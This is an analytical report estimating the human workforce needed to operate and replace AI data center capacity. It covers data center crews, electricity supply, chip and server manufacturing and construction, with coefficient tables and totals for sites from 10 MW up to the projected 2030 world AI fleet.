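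Epoch AI's estimate of the load in Shackelford County is nearly twice the 1.1 GW estimated from floor area. Oracle's forecast of 1,600 jobs therefore works out to 0.8 per MW instead of the 1.4 given in the previous section. The new ratio is close to the central value of 0.7 for data center staff.

According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, Crusoe finished 360 MW of gas turbines at Abilene in January 2026. It has ordered more, which would bring the total to about 1,180 MW, almost the campus's whole load, but it hasn't said where all of them will go. Cleanview expects the turbines to become backup power once the full grid connection is ready. The campus would then depend on both systems.

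On-site supply is easier to keep running when it comes from many small turbines. The largest group on order averages about 34 MW per machine, so when one breaks down, a 1 GW campus loses 3 or 4% of its supply. If the operator keeps 20% more capacity than the load requires, several turbines can be out for repair at once. At 0.08 workers per MW, 1.2 GW of turbines needs a crew of about 100. That seems realistic, because staffing six posts around the clock would take 27 people, at 4.47 per post, leaving about 70 for maintenance, supervision and supplies.

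Double counting the turbine operators would hardly matter. If Oracle's job forecasts already include them, adding them again raises the total by only 0.1 workers per MW.

A campus that generates its own power doesn't need linemen or regional control rooms, but people still have to drill the wells, process the gas and keep the pipeline running. It may need more gas workers than it would on the grid, because small turbines burn more fuel per megawatt. Some wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors also run on grid electricity, so a regional blackout could cut off the campus's gas even if it has no power lines to the outside.

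### One gigawatt, supplied three ways

Take a campus that draws a constant 1 GW.

In the first case, it buys ordinary grid power. Its share of the country's power plant staff is 370 people, and its share of the grid's staff is 680. About 41% of the electricity comes from gas, 18% from coal and 18% from uranium. (The gas share is slightly too high because it is what remains after subtracting only the other large sources.) Gas takes 310 fuel workers per GW, coal 500 and uranium 100, so this mix needs about 240.

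In the second case, the campus has its own gas plant with small turbines and no grid connection. It needs about 100 people at the plant and 450 to supply the gas. Another 20 seems reasonable for the lines and switchgear between the turbines and the buildings.

In the third, a 1 GW reactor stands next to the campus, and a gas plant of the same size serves as backup. The reactor needs 500 people and the gas plant 80. The gas plant runs when the reactor is out of service, which is 9% of the year, or about 33 days. Weighting each fuel's workforce by how much its plant runs gives about 130 fuel workers. The local lines again need 20 people.

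| Supply for a constant 1 GW | Power plants | Fuel | Grid or local lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid mix | 370 | 240 | 680 | 1,290 |
| On-site gas | 100 | 450 | 20 | 570 |
| Nuclear with gas reserve | 580 | 130 | 20 | 730 |

On-site gas needs fewer than half as many people as the grid, almost entirely because it needs no grid workers. With an efficient combined-cycle plant, the on-site total would drop to about 430. But if the grid figure included only high-voltage workers, grid supply would need about 750 people, and on-site gas would lose most of its advantage. The biggest uncertainty in this comparison is therefore how many grid workers to assign to a customer that doesn't use the local distribution network.

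The nuclear campus needs more people than the gas campus, and about 600 of its 730 workers are at or near the site. The gas campus has only about 120 workers at or near its site, and the rest are spread over gas fields and pipelines that also serve other customers. Gas arrives as the turbines burn it, whereas a reactor typically runs for eighteen months or more between refuelings, so losing gas workers would affect a campus much sooner than losing uranium workers.

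### Why not use the world total?

An international estimate gives a much higher coefficient. Power Peak Digest, a trade site, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates 22.6 million people work in electricity generation, transmission, distribution and storage. The world generates roughly 3,600 GW on average, so this is more than 6 workers per MW, compared with 1.05 for American plants and grid combined.

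Part of the gap may exist because the same work takes more people in some countries, but most of it probably comes from differences in which jobs are counted. The IEA found that the electricity sector had added 3.9 million jobs in five years, half of them in solar power. During a solar boom, many people make and install panels, and far fewer maintain them. In the United States, 49% of solar jobs in 2024 were in construction and only 4% in utilities, according to Department of Energy figures cited by the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

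A broad American count comes much closer to the world figure. The Department of Energy counts 1,492,000 workers in transmission, distribution and storage, including construction, manufacturing and services. It counts another 770,000 generation jobs in utilities, construction, wholesale trade and professional services, which brings the total to 4.4 workers per MW. The department also counts anyone who spends part of their time on energy as one worker, so a lawyer with one utility among her clients counts the same as a full-time lineman. The narrower American figures are a better basis for estimating the operating workforce.

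### Choosing the coefficients

Most data centers use the grid, so the central values are those for grid supply, rounded to the nearest 0.05. The low values are for a campus with an efficient gas plant on site, and they assume that extracting the gas takes half the average labor. The high values combine the generation figure for the nuclear campus, the fuel figure for a coal plant, and a grid figure that includes contractors.

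| Workers per MW of facility load | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Fuel | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Grid | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Total | 0.32 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

A 1 GW campus thus accounts for between 320 and 2,000 electricity workers, with a central value of 1,300. The high total is an upper limit, because no real site would combine nuclear staffing with a coal supply. The low total could describe a real campus, but not a whole country's data centers while most of them buy power from the grid.

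## How many people does it take to replace chips, servers and buildings as they wear out?

If a data center's chips last five years on average, its owner has to replace a fifth of them every year. The same calculation, stock divided by service life, applies to buildings and power plants. For a campus that draws 1 GW, replacement work takes about 2,900 people, compared with roughly 2,050 who run the campus and its power supply. The replacement estimate is much less certain, mainly because the people who make AI chips and servers also make many other things.

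### How many chips a gigawatt runs

The most important chips are accelerators, which do most of an AI system's arithmetic. Many of them are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, the Abilene campus is due to have 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in each of its eight buildings, so 400,000 chips will share 1.2 GW of power. That is about 333,000 chips per GW, or 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

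The number of chips per gigawatt changes quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus at 200,000 slightly older chips and 300 MW, or 667,000 chips per GW. It projects that, if past trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 will have two million chips and need 9 GW, or 222,000 per GW. Because each generation of chips draws more power than the last, it is safer to measure labor per megawatt of new hardware than per chip.

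### How long the chips last

Most faults don't destroy a chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,168 GPUs in a University of Illinois supercomputer over 855 days. A reset or reboot cleared many of the errors, although one recovery took 23 hours. Engineers replaced GPUs that repeatedly failed to repair their own memory. The average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time.

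Failure rates can therefore overstate how often hardware needs replacing. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters. Many of these failures needed a repair by the vendor, and repaired hardware can go back into service. If every failure meant scrapping the hardware instead, it would last between 20 months and a little over four years on average.

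*Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous web page, gives a central estimate that 4% of GPUs fail permanently each year. It is a weak source, but its figure is the best available. At that rate, a 1 GW campus would lose about 13,000 of its 333,000 chips a year. The page cites a later version of the Illinois study, which recorded eight cases of one type of lasting memory fault among 608 Nvidia H100 GPUs in 146 days. That is 3.3% a year, though with only eight cases the true rate for that fault could plausibly be from 1.5% to 6.5%.

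In the best-cooled section of Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to over 60% in the warmest. Goedecke cites Titan in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* as evidence against an often-quoted estimate that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. An article by Shilov at Tom's Hardware attributed the estimate to an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced it to a social media post quoting what looks like a paid interview, in which the speaker had a reason to sound confident.

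Titan's GPUs drew less power than today's, so newer ones could wear out faster. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as their predecessor, the A100. But Fortune (2025) reported that Google was still running seven- to eight-year-old accelerators at full utilization. Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server.

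Owners more often replace chips to get better ones than because the old ones have worn out. Investors disagree about how soon this happens, and AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) quotes Michael Burry calling the industry's optimistic estimates of chip lifetimes "fraud." In an analyst's figures reported by Fortune (2026), an H100 made $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, which suggests an economic life of about three years.

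That loss includes the purchase price, spread over the chip's life. But once an owner has paid for a chip, the price no longer matters in deciding whether to keep it running. A more useful test, from Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), is whether electricity and cooling cost more than the chip's output earns. By that test, the H100 is far from retirement. At Colossus, each chip accounts for 1.5 kilowatts, which costs 12 cents an hour if power is 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Digital Citizen reports that H100s rented for between $2 and $3 an hour in 2026, up from just under $2 in January.

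An owner who is short of power and can't get a bigger grid connection has good reason to replace chips before they wear out. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, chips that are five years newer do about 4.3 times as much work with the same electricity.

Five years is a reasonable central value for a chip's average life, counting both failures and retirements. SiliconANGLE describes six years as the emerging accounting standard. The largest training runs use the median chip design for 3.9 years after its release, according to Epoch AI, but the chips can do lighter work afterwards. A range of four to eight years covers most of this evidence.

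If accelerators last five years, a 1 GW campus needs 67,000 new ones a year, and only about a fifth of those replace chips that failed permanently. It needs 83,000 a year if they last four years and 42,000 if they last eight. These figures assume that the campus's power use stays constant. An owner who only wanted to maintain computing capacity could buy far fewer chips, as long as new designs kept improving.

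### The people who make the chips and servers

To turn the industry's headcount into a staffing coefficient, we need to know how much AI hardware it makes in a year. Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip, and estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Sales measured this way have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, roughly 60% of the total, or 12 million H100-equivalents, was sold in 2025.

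Abilene's 1.2 GW will support a million H100-equivalents, so 12 million would draw about 14 GW. At Colossus's ratio of power to computing capacity, they would draw 18 GW. A round figure of 15 GW is closer to the Abilene estimate, and Abilene's chips are probably more typical of 2025.

If a group of workers makes 15 GW of hardware a year, and hardware lasts five years, those workers could sustain 75 GW of compute indefinitely. Dividing the number of workers by 75 gives the number needed per gigawatt.

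The chip manufacturer TSMC employed 90,557 people in 2025, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*. The number who count as working on AI depends on the rule used to divide them between AI and other work.

One way to estimate AI's share of TSMC's workers is to count wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the 3.2–3.5 million wafers made in 2025 with the 3- to 5-nanometer processes that current accelerators need. That is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC's total shipments were equivalent to 15 million wafers of the same size, so AI's share is 2.7%, or 2,400 workers. This is probably too low, because wafers for advanced chips go through more steps than wafers for simple chips.

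AI's share of TSMC's work is higher when measured by revenue. TSMC (2026) earned 63% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 from the 3- and 5-nanometer processes. If 12% of that is for AI, AI's share is 7.6%, or about 6,800 workers. But TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins an accelerator's chips and memory into one unit. Epoch AI finds that AI chip designers spend slightly more on packaging than on the logic chips. Including packaging roughly doubles AI's share of TSMC's revenue, to about 15%, or 14,000 workers. Assigning workers by revenue may overstate the number, because advanced wafers sell for several times as much as older ones but probably don't take several times as much labor.

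The broadest rule uses TSMC's "high performance computing" category, which was 58% of revenue in 2025. The same share of its workforce would be 53,000 workers, but the category also includes networking chips and processors for ordinary computers.

| Rule for dividing TSMC's workforce | AI share | Workers | Workers per MW of compute base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers of every generation | 2.7% | 2,400 | 0.03 |
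| Revenue from 3–5 nm wafers | 7.6% | 6,800 | 0.09 |
| The same, with packaging | about 15% | 14,000 | 0.18 |
| All high-performance computing revenue | 58% | 53,000 | 0.70 |

The choice of rule changes the answer more than twentyfold. Dividing by the number of chips would be even worse, because an accelerator takes up many times the wafer area of a phone chip. The third rule gives the best central estimate because it is the only one that includes packaging but excludes other kinds of computing.

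Memory probably takes more people than TSMC's part of the work. Accelerators use stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and AI chips used more than 90% of the supply in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites Micron's estimate that the HBM market was worth $35 billion that year. SK Hynix and Micron also make ordinary memory, so their total headcounts aren't a good measure of how many people make HBM. TSMC's revenue in late 2025 was running at nearly $1.5 million per employee a year, going by the growth rates in Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If memory makers earn $1 million per worker a year, which is an assumption, AI's share of the HBM market represents the work of about 32,000 people.

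An estimate based on component costs is similar. By the end of 2025, memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components, compared with 28–29% for logic chips and packaging combined. If a dollar spent on memory takes as much labor as a dollar spent at TSMC, the 14,000 workers there imply about 31,000 in memory. Both estimates could be too high, since HBM has been scarce and scarcity raises prices without adding workers.

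The share of equipment makers' work that is for AI is harder to estimate. ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, has 44,027 employees, according to Stock Analysis. If we assume that all the large equipment makers together employ 150,000 people and that 15% of their work is for AI, that work takes about 23,000 people. Much of their current work is for new factories rather than replacing worn-out machines, so replacement alone might need only half as many.

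The last step is assembling the servers. The companies that do it also build phones, laptops and ordinary servers, so this estimate starts from the labor needed per accelerator. At Abilene's ratio, 15 GW of hardware contains 5 million accelerators. If each one takes 20 hours of labor, including its share of circuit boards, power supplies, network equipment, rack assembly and testing, the total is 100 million hours a year, or 50,000 full-time workers. The 20 hours are a guess, and assembly is the largest item in the chip and server total, so a staffing figure from a server factory would improve the estimate more than anything else.

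The count excludes chip designers because making more of an existing chip requires no new design. Broadcom, which helps Google design its accelerators, has 37,000 employees. Without chip designers, the yearly gains in efficiency would stop, but factories could still make replacements.

| People making AI hardware, worldwide | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, including packaging | 5,000 | 14,000 | 53,000 |
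| High-bandwidth memory | 16,000 | 32,000 | 45,000 |
| Chipmaking equipment | 11,000 | 23,000 | 45,000 |
| Server assembly | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 57,000 | 119,000 | 243,000 |
| Average hardware life | 8 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| Workers per MW of compute base | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

In the low column, the TSMC figure is twice the wafer-based figure, to allow for packaging, and the other figures are half the central ones. In the high column, the TSMC figure is based on high-performance computing revenue, the memory figure is based on the assumption that memory makers earn only $700,000 per worker, and the equipment and assembly figures are twice the central ones.

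The central total of 119,000 people is the workforce of a fast-growing industry. Replacing a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would take 4 million each year, a third of the number sold in 2025. Most of these people are therefore adding to the world's computing capacity and would not be needed just to maintain it.

### Buildings, power plants and heavy equipment

Data centers last longer than the chips inside them. CSIS estimates 5 person-years of labor per megawatt of data center, which comes to 0.25 workers per megawatt when spread over 20 years. It estimates 6 person-years per megawatt of power generation, which adds 0.2 workers per megawatt, assuming a power plant lasts 30 years. Its estimate for transmission lines, 0.05 person-years per megawatt, is too small to matter when spread over decades.

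These coefficients are rougher than they look because CSIS set the totals as inputs to its model and used federal data only to divide them among trades. For data centers, this gives about 1,800 hours of electricians' work per megawatt. The figures cover only work on the building site.

The coefficient for generation applies to each megawatt of plant capacity, so the number of workers depends on how the campus gets its power. A campus that runs on a reactor with a gas plant in reserve needs 2.1 MW of capacity per megawatt of load, which brings the annual figure to about 0.4 workers. The 5.6 MW of solar panels in the earlier example would bring it to 1.1, if solar farms took as much labor per megawatt as other plants.

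Factory workers make the transformers, switchgear, generators, chillers and pumps that construction crews install. Pilz and colleagues put the computing hardware at Colossus at $7 billion, or $23 million per megawatt. Goedecke says server racks take 50–70% of data center spending, so everything else, including land, power and cooling, would cost $10–23 million per megawatt. If $5 million of that pays for manufactured equipment, and manufacturers sell $300,000 worth per worker each year, the equipment takes about 17 person-years of work per megawatt. Spread over 20 years, that is about 0.8 workers per megawatt.

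That is nearly twice the combined on-site construction figure for the data center and power plant. Both the $5 million and the $300,000 are assumptions, so the true value could easily be half or double.

| Workers per MW of facility load | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Data center construction | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Power plant construction | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
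| Transformers, cooling and similar equipment | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Total | 1.25 | 2.85 | 6.35 |

The low construction estimate assumes that data centers last 25 years, and the high one assumes 15. For power plants, the low estimate assumes a 40-year life, and the high one is for the reactor with a reserve. Replacing what wears out at a 1 GW campus takes between 1,250 and 6,350 workers. Chips and servers account for more than half of the central estimate and most of the uncertainty.

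### The smallest industry that can make a leading chip

All of these coefficients are proportional shares. For a small compute base, the chip industry's minimum scale is far larger.

A 10 MW base has about 3,300 accelerators and needs 670 new ones a year. Its share of the workforce that makes chips and servers is 16 people. It needs roughly 50 logic wafers a year, or one a week. The world's advanced chip factories produce 50 wafers in about eight minutes, but no factory makes one leading-edge wafer a week with a handful of staff.

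If no smaller firms could do the job, the entire workforces of the existing firms count. TSMC and ASML together have about 135,000 employees. The other equipment makers account for 106,000 of the assumed total of 150,000, and one memory maker adds 40,000. That brings the minimum to about 280,000, not counting these firms' suppliers.

That is too high for a bare minimum, because TSMC also runs factories for older kinds of chips, has several new plants under construction and serves 534 customers. If a fifth of the 280,000 could keep one production line of each kind going, the minimum would be about 56,000, which is still 3,500 times the proportional share of 16. The fraction is a guess, and nobody seems to have published a better one.

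Some firms in the chain are easier to replace than ASML. Samsung and Intel could partly substitute for TSMC because they also make advanced chips, but TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes both as lagging at 3 nanometers. AI chips also need advanced packaging because, as Epoch AI explains, conventional methods can't fit enough connections between the logic chip and its memory. Several companies besides TSMC offer advanced packaging, and TrendForce reports that orders TSMC couldn't fill were going to SPIL, Amkor and Intel. More than one company makes HBM. Server assembly should be the easiest step to shrink, because a small workshop can put together a few hundred machines.

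Simpler chips would need a smaller industry, but switching to slightly older ones would save few people. According to figures Goedecke cites, a B100, one of the Blackwell GPUs, draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. Replacing B100s with A100s would therefore cut computing power by 60% for the same electricity. The A100s could be made without ASML's newest machines, since TSMC made them with an older process, but they would still require a large modern factory, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

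Going back to much older chips would save more labor. TSMC was already making chips for other companies on a large scale in 2000, when it had 15,880 employees according to Stock Analysis, about a sixth of today's workforce. But if computing power per watt has grown by a factor of 1.34 a year since then, chips from 2000 would do about 1/1,500 as much work with the same electricity. That rate comes from AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025, so applying it to a period four times as long gives only a rough estimate. By this estimate, a 10 MW data center full of chips from 2000 would match about two of the accelerators at Abilene.

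## What do the figures add up to for compute bases of different sizes?

A data center campus that draws 1 GW takes about 4,900 workers. Roughly 2,050 run it and its power supply, and 2,850 replace what wears out. At the same rates, all the AI hardware sold by the end of 2025 would take about 147,000 workers. Both totals count only a proportional share of the larger workforces involved. The smallest workforce that could sustain even a 10 MW site is tens of thousands of people, most of them in chipmaking.

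### The two formulas

The proportional total is:

W = P × (d + k·g + f + t + r)

P is the facility load in megawatts. Four of the terms in brackets are workers per megawatt of that load: d for the data center and its network links, f for fuel, t for the grid and r for replacement. The size of power plant crews depends on capacity, so their term combines g, the number of workers per megawatt of capacity, with k, the megawatts of capacity needed for each megawatt of load.

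American power plants have roughly 1,300 GW of capacity and serve an average load of 515 GW, so k is about 2.5 and g is about 0.15. Multiplying them gives the earlier figure of 0.37 workers per megawatt of load, or 0.35 after rounding.

For a campus with its own gas turbines, k is smaller. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reliable on-site gas power requires 30% to 70% more capacity than the load, so k is 1.3 to 1.7. The earlier calculation for on-site gas allowed only 20%. The correction adds few workers. At 0.08 workers per megawatt of capacity, a 1 GW campus would need 104 to 136 people at its gas plant instead of about 100.

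The minimum-scale total adds up the industries one at a time:

M = max(P × c₁, m₁) + max(P × c₂, m₂) + …

Here c is an industry's staffing coefficient and m is its minimum workforce. For each industry, the formula takes the larger of the share and the minimum.

### One gigawatt, line by line

| Workers for a 1 GW campus | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center crew | 300 | 700 | 1,600 |
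| Network links | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Power plants | 100 | 350 | 600 |
| Fuel | 200 | 250 | 500 |
| Grid | 20 | 700 | 900 |
| **Operating workforce** | **670** | **2,050** | **3,750** |
| Chips and servers | 500 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Transformers, cooling and similar equipment | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Construction of data centers and power plants | 350 | 450 | 750 |
| **Operating plus replacement** | **1,920** | **4,900** | **10,100** |

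Only about one worker in seven belongs to the campus's own crew. Another 1,300 people work in the electricity system, and 2,850 work in factories and on building sites.

Campuses of about this size now exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest in November 2026 at 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. These figures cover only the power drawn by computing equipment (IT power), not cooling, so the facility loads are higher. For the site in Shackelford County, Epoch AI converts 1.4 GW of IT power into about 2 GW of facility load. At the same ratio, Abilene's facility load would be almost 1.2 GW, which matches its planned size.

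### How big are the fleets?

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity in gigawatts over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates a 90% chance that these figures refer to IT power (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). If so, the facility load at the end of 2025 was 1.1 to 1.7 times as high, or 2.1 to 3.2 GW. A value of 2.5 GW seems reasonable and is about 8% of the world total used below. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents are about 9% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

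That fleet has certainly grown since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions outside forecasts of 5–6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI told investors in a memo that it expects to reach 30 GW by 2030, but the memo was meant to show that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic.

Epoch AI estimates the world's maximum AI power demand by multiplying the number of AI chips sold by each chip's maximum power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and losses. The result is about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand. This assumes that every chip sold is installed and running at maximum power, but some are still waiting for installation. If installation takes one quarter, Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation, which would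 reduce the total from 30 GW to 24 GW.

Electricity statistics offer a check. The IEA puts the consumption of all data centers at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average load of 55 GW. AI hardware drawing a constant 30 GW would account for more than half of that, which seems too much. The agency also expects consumption at AI-focused data centers to triple by 2030, and TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish news report on the agency's latest outlook, puts the increase in annual consumption at about 350 terawatt-hours. Tripling adds twice the starting level, so the starting level is about 175 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 20 GW. This result is rough because the two figures come from different IEA reports with slightly different starting dates. An average of 20 GW is compatible with a fleet that had 24 GW in operation by December, although it looks a little high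 for a year of rapid growth.

The totals below use 30 GW, because technicians have to maintain and replace hardware however hard it runs. The number of electricity workers depends more on the average draw. If the average draw is 20 GW, the world's AI fleet accounts for 26,000 electricity workers instead of 39,000, and the overall total falls from 147,000 to 134,000.

A reasonable middle value for AI capacity in 2030 is 120 GW. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the IEA expects another 120 GW of data centers by then, with AI facilities making up about 75%. That would add 90 GW to the existing 30 GW, for a total of 120 GW. The 90 GW is uncertain, because Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) applies the 75% to growth in electricity use instead of capacity. But McKinsey's *Data center demands*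 forecasts that AI capacity will grow by a factor of 3.5, which would turn 30 GW into 105 GW.

Other estimates for 2030 and 2031 differ widely. If AI-focused consumption triples from 175 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, the average load will be about 60 GW. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects 370 GW of AI capacity by 2031.

### The totals

| Compute base | Facility load | Operating: low | Operating: central | Operating: high | With replacement: low | With replacement: central | With replacement: high |
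|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small site | 10 MW | 20 | 39 | 56 | 32 | 67 | 119 |
| One large campus | 1 GW | 670 | 2,050 | 3,750 | 1,900 | 4,900 | 10,100 |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 2.5 GW | 2,800 | 5,100 | 9,400 | 5,900 | 12,000 | 25,000 |
| The world's AI fleet, end of 2025 | 30 GW | 33,000 | 62,000 | 113,000 | 71,000 | 147,000 | 303,000 |
| The world's AI fleet in 2030 | 120 GW | 132,000 | 246,000 | 450,000 | 282,000 | 588,000 | 1,212,000 |

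A small site has more staff per megawatt than a campus, so the 10 MW row uses an adjusted data center crew of 16, 25 or 34. The low electricity figure assumes an on-site gas plant, so the low totals for the three fleets instead use 0.75 electricity workers per megawatt, the figure for grid supply when only high-voltage workers are counted.

The world totals may still be too low. The central value for data center crews, 0.7 per megawatt, comes from new AI campuses, and much of the world's AI hardware is in ordinary buildings. Asianet Newsable reports that the 93 purpose-built AI sites the IEA tracks had reached only 17 GW by September 2026. If half of the 30 GW fleet has crews as large as Virginia's, the total rises by 13,500 people.

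Nearly all the coefficients for running the equipment are also American. The type of fuel makes little difference to the number of fuel workers. TRT Haber reports that in 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centers and coal about half of it for Chinese ones. At American productivity, supplying that gas takes 0.19 fuel workers per megawatt and supplying that coal takes 0.25, both close to the central value of 0.25 for the whole mix. But Chinese mines and grid companies may well employ more people for the same output, and the calculation doesn't correct for that.

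The totals are for a fleet that stays the same size. Maintaining 30 GW takes about 48,000 people making chips and servers, compared with about 119,000 who did that work in 2025, when the industry was expanding. The fleet has also grown since the end of that year. Europe 2031's forecast implies growth of about 65% a year, which would bring the fleet to 50 GW by the end of 2026 and the central total to about 245,000 people.

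### Which input moves the total most?

The next table changes one input at a time for a 1 GW campus and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input varied from low to high | Lowest total | Highest total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 3,800 | 7,300 | 3,500 |
| Data center crew | 4,500 | 5,800 | 1,300 |
| Transformers, cooling and similar equipment | 4,500 | 5,700 | 1,200 |
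| Grid | 4,220 | 5,100 | 880 |
| Power plant crews | 4,650 | 5,150 | 500 |
| Construction | 4,800 | 5,200 | 400 |
| Fuel | 4,850 | 5,150 | 300 |

Chips and servers matter more than the next two inputs combined, partly because of how long the hardware lasts. With the same number of workers making chips and servers, an average hardware life of four years instead of eight adds about 1,000 people to the campus's total. The total also changes by about 1,000 when the labor for assembling and testing a server, guessed at 20 hours per accelerator, goes from half that time to double. The rule for dividing TSMC's workforce between AI and other customers accounts for about 640.

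For the operating workforce alone, the data center crew matters most, followed by the grid.

The size of the fleet can affect the total more than any coefficient. The central total for the early 2030s rises from 294,000 people at 60 GW to 1.8 million at 370 GW, a sixfold range. At 120 GW, the range of coefficients changes the total about fourfold.

### Why the errors don't cancel

In a sum of many uncertain numbers, some will be too high and others too low, so part of the error should cancel. Adding up the low and high columns of the 1 GW table gives a range of 1,900 to 10,100, which allows for no cancelling. For independent errors, the usual rule is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. If the errors in the table were independent, and the low and high figures were equally unlikely extremes for each line, the range for the total would be about 3,500 to 7,600.

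But many of the errors aren't independent. The calculation divides the figures for TSMC, memory, chipmaking equipment and server assembly by the same 75 GW, which is 15 GW of hardware a year times a life of five years. If the industry made 18 GW in 2025, all four estimates are too high by a fifth. The estimates for TSMC and memory also both use revenue to measure labor, so a shortage that raises the price of AI parts makes both too high.

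The power plant and grid figures are also both based on Department of Energy surveys, so the department's way of counting people who work only partly on energy raises both.

Adding more sites doesn't cancel out an error in the staffing coefficient. If large campuses need 1.0 data center workers per megawatt instead of 0.7, the estimate would be 300 people too low for a single 1 GW campus and 9,000 too low for thirty. Differences between campuses would average out, because some managers hire more people and others fewer, but an error in the coefficient affects every campus in the same direction.

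The realistic range for a 1 GW campus is therefore wider than 3,500 to 7,600 people, but probably narrower than 1,900 to 10,100. The causes of error differ between, say, the grid and the memory makers, so the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

### Where minimum scale takes over

The minimum-scale total needs a minimum workforce for each industry, and these estimates are much less well supported than the coefficients. For chipmaking, the earlier estimate was 56,000, a fifth of the 280,000 people at the firms that a leading-edge chip depends on. For heavy equipment such as turbines, transformers and chillers, the assumed minimum is 10,000 people, enough to keep one factory of each kind open. For electricity, it is 250 people, enough to run a small gas plant, the wells that supply it and a short pipeline. Server assembly and construction can shrink to about 100 people each.

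| Compute base | Proportional total | Minimum-scale total | Minimum-scale total if the chip firms can't shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 67 | 66,000 | 290,000 |
| 1 GW | 4,900 | 69,000 | 293,000 |
| 2.5 GW | 12,000 | 74,000 | 298,000 |
| 30 GW | 147,000 | 175,000 | 399,000 |
| 120 GW | 588,000 | 588,000 | 756,000 |

The minimum-scale total hardly changes between 10 MW and 2.5 GW, although the load grows 250-fold, because the same chip factories and equipment makers have to exist at either size. The proportional share of heavy equipment workers reaches the minimum at about 12.5 GW, and the share of chipmakers does at about 60 GW. Above about 60 GW, the minimum-scale and proportional totals are the same. If the chip firms need all 280,000 of their present workers, the totals don't meet until about 300 GW.

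Today's world fleet is large enough that its proportional share of workers isn't far below the minimum, but a single laboratory's share is. OpenAI's is about 12,000 workers. If it were the only customer left, it would need about 74,000, and more if the suppliers of those firms can't shrink either.

Replacement causes almost all of this gap. If nobody replaces anything, a 10 MW site needs about 280 people and a 1 GW campus needs its usual 2,050. The main exception is a campus that has to stay on a regional grid in its present form. The minimum for such a campus in Abilene would include the about 28,000 people who run the power plants and high-voltage lines for most of Texas.

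On these figures, it takes thousands of people to run one large campus or staff one laboratory's operations. Running the world's AI fleet takes tens of thousands, as does supporting a small compute base that needs its own minimal chip industry. The count reaches hundreds of thousands if it includes the people who make replacement hardware for the whole world fleet, or if even a small base needs today's chip firms fully staffed.

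Excluding the supporting workforce, no compute base that exists today needs a million people. At 4.9 workers per megawatt, the total passes one million at about 204 GW, or at 99 GW if every coefficient is at its high value. An estimate for today's fleet can reach the millions only if it also counts the people who supply these workers and their employers.

### Human workers and digital workers

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could run about 7 million digital workers, assuming a fleet of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is smaller than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Scaled from the later fleet's power draw, the smaller fleet would have drawn about 1.6 GW. Keeping it running would take 7,700 human workers, including replacement, or one for about every 900 digital workers.

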